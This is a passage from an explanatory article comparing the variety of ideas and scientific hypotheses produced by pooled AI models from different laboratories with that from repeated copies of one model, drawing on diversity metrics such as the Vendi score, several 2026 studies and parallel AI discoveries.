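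| Ten calls | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that at least one answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of either model | 13% | 70% |
| Five copies of each | 2% | 94% |

The percentages are averages over the two batteries. Mixing the models makes the vote worse because it dilutes the better model's answers on each battery. But if the chemists can test every suggestion, mixing makes success much more likely, because one of the models has a good chance on each battery.

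The second advantage holds for any two models. If one attempt by A solves a problem with probability p and one by B with probability q, the chance that five attempts by each all fail is (1 − p)⁵(1 − q)⁵. This is never more than the average of (1 − p)¹⁰ and (1 − q)¹⁰, the chances that ten copies of A or ten copies of B all fail. Splitting the attempts is therefore at least as good as picking one model at random, and better whenever p and q differ. If the chemists could tell which model was better on a given problem, ten copies of that model would do better still.

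Variety from random sampling also helps more when answers can be tested. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of a Qwen model from 0.2 to 1.0. This made it more likely that at least one of 30 copies was right, but it did not make voting more accurate, because the additional answers were spread over different mistakes. Across their five sets of questions, the chance that at least one copy was right rose by about 5 to 20 percentage points as the group grew from one to 30, while the accuracy of voting barely improved.

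Real checks are imperfect and take time. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 tests, yet 21 later failed, most on only a few hundred inputs in a million. For the chemists, a false explanation may pass a test if several mechanisms would produce the same result. If each test takes a month, they may have time to try only three of the ten suggestions, so a true cause that appears once at the bottom of the list could go untested.

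## Ideas and hypotheses from several labs' models compared with copies of one

A team can test only the explanations that somebody proposes. If models from ten laboratories suggest many more mechanisms for a battery's failure than ten copies of one model do, they are worth using even though they share many errors. To find out whether they do, researchers have to count ideas that partly overlap, because hypotheses about the same battery always have something in common but are rarely identical.

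### The Vendi score

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a count of this kind, based on ecologists' measure of the effective number of species in a habitat. The calculation has three steps.

1. Score the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With n items, this gives a table of n rows and n columns.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ. These n numbers add up to 1 and show how evenly the items spread over n perpendicular directions.
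3. Put the eigenvalues into the formula for an effective number, in the same place as the shares of different metaphors for time:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two hypotheses with similarity s have the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity of the two hypotheses | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
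| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

The score's meaning depends on how the user measures similarity. If the chemists give two hypotheses a similarity of 1 when both name the same mechanism and 0 otherwise, the score is an effective number of mechanisms. If they use the cosine between text embeddings, as most studies do, shared topic and wording also lower the score.

Like the effective number of metaphors, the Vendi Score gives little weight to rare items. This matters because the one hypothesis in ten that differs from the rest may be right. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions that are more sensitive to rare items. One would raise the score for a nine-to-one split from 1.4 to 1.9.

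### Ten hypotheses from ten models

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, used the Vendi score to compare hypotheses from different models with hypotheses from copies of one model. They tested 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5. Each model read 102 scientific papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 from the journal PLOS Biology. For each paper, it wrote ten new, testable hypotheses, each one sentence long and written without seeing the earlier ones.

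| Set of ten hypotheses | Vendi score, materials | Vendi score, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from one model about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| One from each of ten models about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one increased the effective number of hypotheses by 24% in materials science and 19% in biology. The number rose for every paper, but Bisht and colleagues consider the increase small and conclude that a research community gains only limited variety by consulting several AI systems.

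The average similarities behind these scores show where the gain comes from.

| New hypotheses compared | Similarity, materials | Similarity, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Roughly three quarters of the drop comes from changing the model and the rest from changing the company. By this measure, the chemists could get most of the available variety by using several models from one company.

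The Vendi scores mostly restate these averages on a scale that is easier to interpret, so they are not separate evidence. If all ten hypotheses had a similarity of 0.72 to one another, the score would be 3.1, and at 0.64 it would be 3.8.

By distance (1 minus similarity), hypotheses from different companies' models were 29% farther apart than one model's repeated hypotheses, in both fields. For the general prompts that Qiu and colleagues used, the figure was 74%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different kinds of text, but one possible reason for the smaller gain is that one model's hypotheses already varied more. They were 0.28 apart on average for a materials paper, compared with 0.10 for the model's answers to a general prompt.

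### Weaknesses of the experiment

In the data from Schaeffer and colleagues, answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differed. Ten hypotheses with that similarity to one another would have a Vendi score of only 3.2, even if each named a different mechanism, so a score of 2.9 doesn't mean that the models had about three ideas.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives examples where embeddings poorly measure how similar ideas are. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

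As with general prompts, part of the apparent gain from using different models may come from differences in style rather than ideas. Bisht and colleagues found that models that wrote longer hypotheses tended to produce more similar ones when prompted repeatedly (a correlation of 0.74 in materials science), but length was only weakly related to similarity between models (0.32). Length therefore doesn't explain why different models' hypotheses looked alike, though it may have inflated the repetition within some models.

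The task also encouraged agreement. Every model received the same paper and was told to base its hypothesis on a gap or open question that the paper identified. Authors usually name only a few of these. The chemists would start from a problem instead of a paper, so their models might draw on different parts of the literature, but the models might also all turn to the same well-known studies. This experiment can't show which is more likely.

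Each hypothesis was also a quick, single answer, and at least half of the models ran at a low reasoning setting. In a long investigation, a small difference at the start could lead two models to run different experiments and reach different theories. Shared experimental results could equally make their theories more similar. Bisht and colleagues doubt that adding tools and automated critics would help, because critics can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. They cite research in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in AI agents' success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But that research didn't measure the variety of ideas, and an agent that runs an experiment learns something that no model knew beforehand.

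Most importantly, Bisht and colleagues did not compare the models' hypotheses with those of humans. Ten biologists who read the same paper might also propose a handful of closely related hypotheses. The score for ten different papers can't replace that comparison, because ten extensions of one study would be expected to vary less. Bisht and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, so the extra variety could consist of better or worse ideas.

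In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 81 design problems and five models from five providers. Even when prompts raised the novelty of individual ideas, the models' solutions remained similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. This extends the finding beyond science, but the study has two of the same weaknesses: it relied on embeddings and had no human group.

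### Pooled product ideas and the human range

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), people and models both had to invent products for college students that would cost less than $50. The human ideas came from a product design course. The researchers generated 2,000 ideas with each of four companies' models and drew 25 from each to make a mixed pool of 100. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between ideas.

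| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Pool of four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The pool's variety came close to the human level, and the difference was not statistically significant. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore recommend pooling as an easy way to restore variety.

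Pooling accounts for only part of the pool's diversity, because three of the four models were already close to the human level on their own. The pool's diversity was 0.027 higher than the single models' average, but only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, which is within the margin of error. These figures imply that ideas from two different models were about 0.77 apart on average, and ideas from the same model about 0.74. Giving GPT-4o alone a range of random personas raised its diversity from 0.679 to 0.757, nearly as high as the pool's.

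How a team uses copies of one model can matter more than how many companies' models it uses. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when each session wrote a list of 100 ideas, but only 0.452 when separate sessions wrote one idea each. A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier ideas, which separate sessions can't do because they have no access to each other's output. Bisht and colleagues obtained their ten hypotheses from separate sessions, so their score of 2.9 may understate what one model can do. A fairer test would also ask one model for ten different hypotheses at once.

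A pool of AI ideas can be as varied as a pool of human ideas without including similar ones. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this overlap by finding the closest GPT-4o idea to each of 200 human ideas. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance to the closest one fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the human idea hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the four-company pool, so they can't say whether other laboratories' models would produce the ideas that GPT-4o missed.

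A company may lose little by missing those ideas. The farther a human idea was from any model's idea, the less interested potential customers were in buying the product. This reasoning doesn't apply to scientific hypotheses, because a hypothesis that few people find attractive may still be true.

Deng and colleagues compared people and copies more closely, asking 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each under matching instructions. To avoid relying on embeddings, they had a model classify every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it served and the type of product. People's ideas covered 208 combinations, while the model's covered 89. People's ideas were therefore more varied, although embeddings made the gap look two to three times as large in statistical terms.

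Copies of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave even more similar first ideas. When Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with it, the first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 14.3 for ten people's first ideas. The minimum is 3, because every idea has one category of each of three kinds. A model from another laboratory could add much more variety, provided that it doesn't start with the same product. Deng and colleagues did not mix models, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would.

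### Why originality scores don't show different ideas

A large difference between models doesn't necessarily mean that they contribute different ideas. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, collecting 100 answers from each model to each of ten versions of the prompt. An automated system rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the prompt and differences between repeated answers.

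| Source of variation | Average originality of an answer | Number of ideas in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers from one model to one prompt | 11% | 34% |

These percentages measure how good or how numerous the ideas were, not which ideas the models proposed. They therefore don't show that changing the model produces about four times as much variety as asking the same model again.

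Suppose one model always suggests a raft, a lamp and a bird feeder, and another always suggests those three plus a vase and a pencil pot. The second model adds only two unoriginal ideas, but they lower its average originality every time, so the choice of model explains all the variation in scores. Two models could also have identical scores without sharing any ideas.

The small share for repeated answers is also misleading. An answer contained about 48 ideas on average, and its score was the average originality of those ideas. Averaging cancels out most of the random variation between individual ideas, so one model's answers could contain quite different ideas each time and still receive nearly the same score.

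Haase and colleagues show that the choice of model affects the quality of a list. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality but wrote the fewest ideas, about 14 per answer, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 150. To find out what a second model adds, someone would have to match ideas across the models' answers and count those that appear in only one model's.

### The gap between human and model research ideas

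Models from different laboratories can also propose ideas that differ but are of the same general kind. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this pattern using 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek then each read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea.

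An automatic classifier sorted both the published ideas and the models' ideas into seven categories of motivation and seven of method. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a test set. The last two rows of the table show the study's measure of variety converted into effective numbers.

| | Published papers | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
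| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of motivations, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of summaries of their ideas, compared with 2% for published ideas. People more often proposed replacing one component or separating two things that others had confused. In the chemists' case, a typical model might suggest combining a protective coating with an electrolyte additive, while a researcher might question whether the standard test of battery capacity measures the right thing.

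Mixing the models' ideas would not remove this bias. Each model justified between 47% and 64% of its ideas by a need to connect separate work, so the proportion in any mixture would also fall within that range. A mixture might connect more varied topics, but it would still neglect other kinds of research. The bias grew when Chen and colleagues switched on reasoning mode in a small Qwen model, where the proportion rose from 50% to 71%, and in a DeepSeek model, where it rose from 52% to 59%.

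The comparison with people is not quite even. The published ideas come from thousands of research teams, while each model is a single source, and an individual scientist may also favour one kind of idea. The models' ideas are first proposals, whereas published papers have survived experiments and peer review, and researchers may have tried and abandoned many combinations that never reached print. Giving a model several related papers also encourages it to connect them, although the bias persisted when Chen and colleagues reworded the prompt.

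Chen and colleagues also compared the content of ideas based on the same earlier works. The Qwen and DeepSeek models' ideas were more similar to each other (average embedding similarity of 0.83) than to the published idea (0.72 for Qwen and 0.78 for DeepSeek). A language model had rewritten the published ideas in the same format, which reduces the effect of style. They did not report how similar each model's ideas were across repeated runs, so the results can't show how much variety the second laboratory's model added.

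### When two laboratories' systems make the same discovery

In late 2026, systems from different laboratories solved some of the same research problems at almost the same time. Shared results are weak evidence that the systems search for ideas in the same way unless they also used the same method.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026. The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. It means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Researchers had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s.

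The theorem is true, so two systems that settled the question correctly had to reach the same conclusion, but their proofs could share every important step or none. Both companies released versions for the proof checker Lean, so mathematicians can compare the arguments in detail. Even if the proofs match closely, the reason could be that both systems learned from the same decades of published attempts.

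The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 are less informative because Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods. In a joint statement, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms either, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies' systems used the same approach or even found the same weaknesses.

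More is public about the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Two groups proved related but different results. In September 2026, OpenAI's system proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents reached the result in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, and they published preprints with computer-checkable proofs. In November, they released a proof for the case with no outside force.

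The dispute is over whether the work was independent. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the methods are similar because people passed on an idea. OpenAI's account would make the case better evidence that separate efforts can arrive at similar methods, but it still would not be a clean comparison of two laboratories' systems, because two expert mathematicians guided one of the efforts.

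All of these cases also involve problems that many people already wanted to solve. If two laboratories tried the same 100 famous problems and each independently solved 20, they would be expected to solve four of the same ones by chance, and those four would attract the most attention. To judge how alike the systems are, researchers would need to know which problems each laboratory attempted and which ones only one of them solved.

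Copies of one model can produce the same kind of coincidence. In July 2026, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Scientific American reports that both credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. The teams have since discussed merging their papers, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. A popular problem and a newly capable tool may be enough to explain the timing. The case still illustrates a drawback of relying on one model, since two research groups worked toward the same result. The discoveries by Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems suggest that using different laboratories' models won't always prevent such duplication.

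Human scientists also make the same discoveries independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, using different notation and starting from different problems, and their supporters argued for years over whether Leibniz had borrowed from Newton. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth. They were still not interchangeable, since Wallace later argued that natural selection could not account for the human mind and Darwin disagreed.
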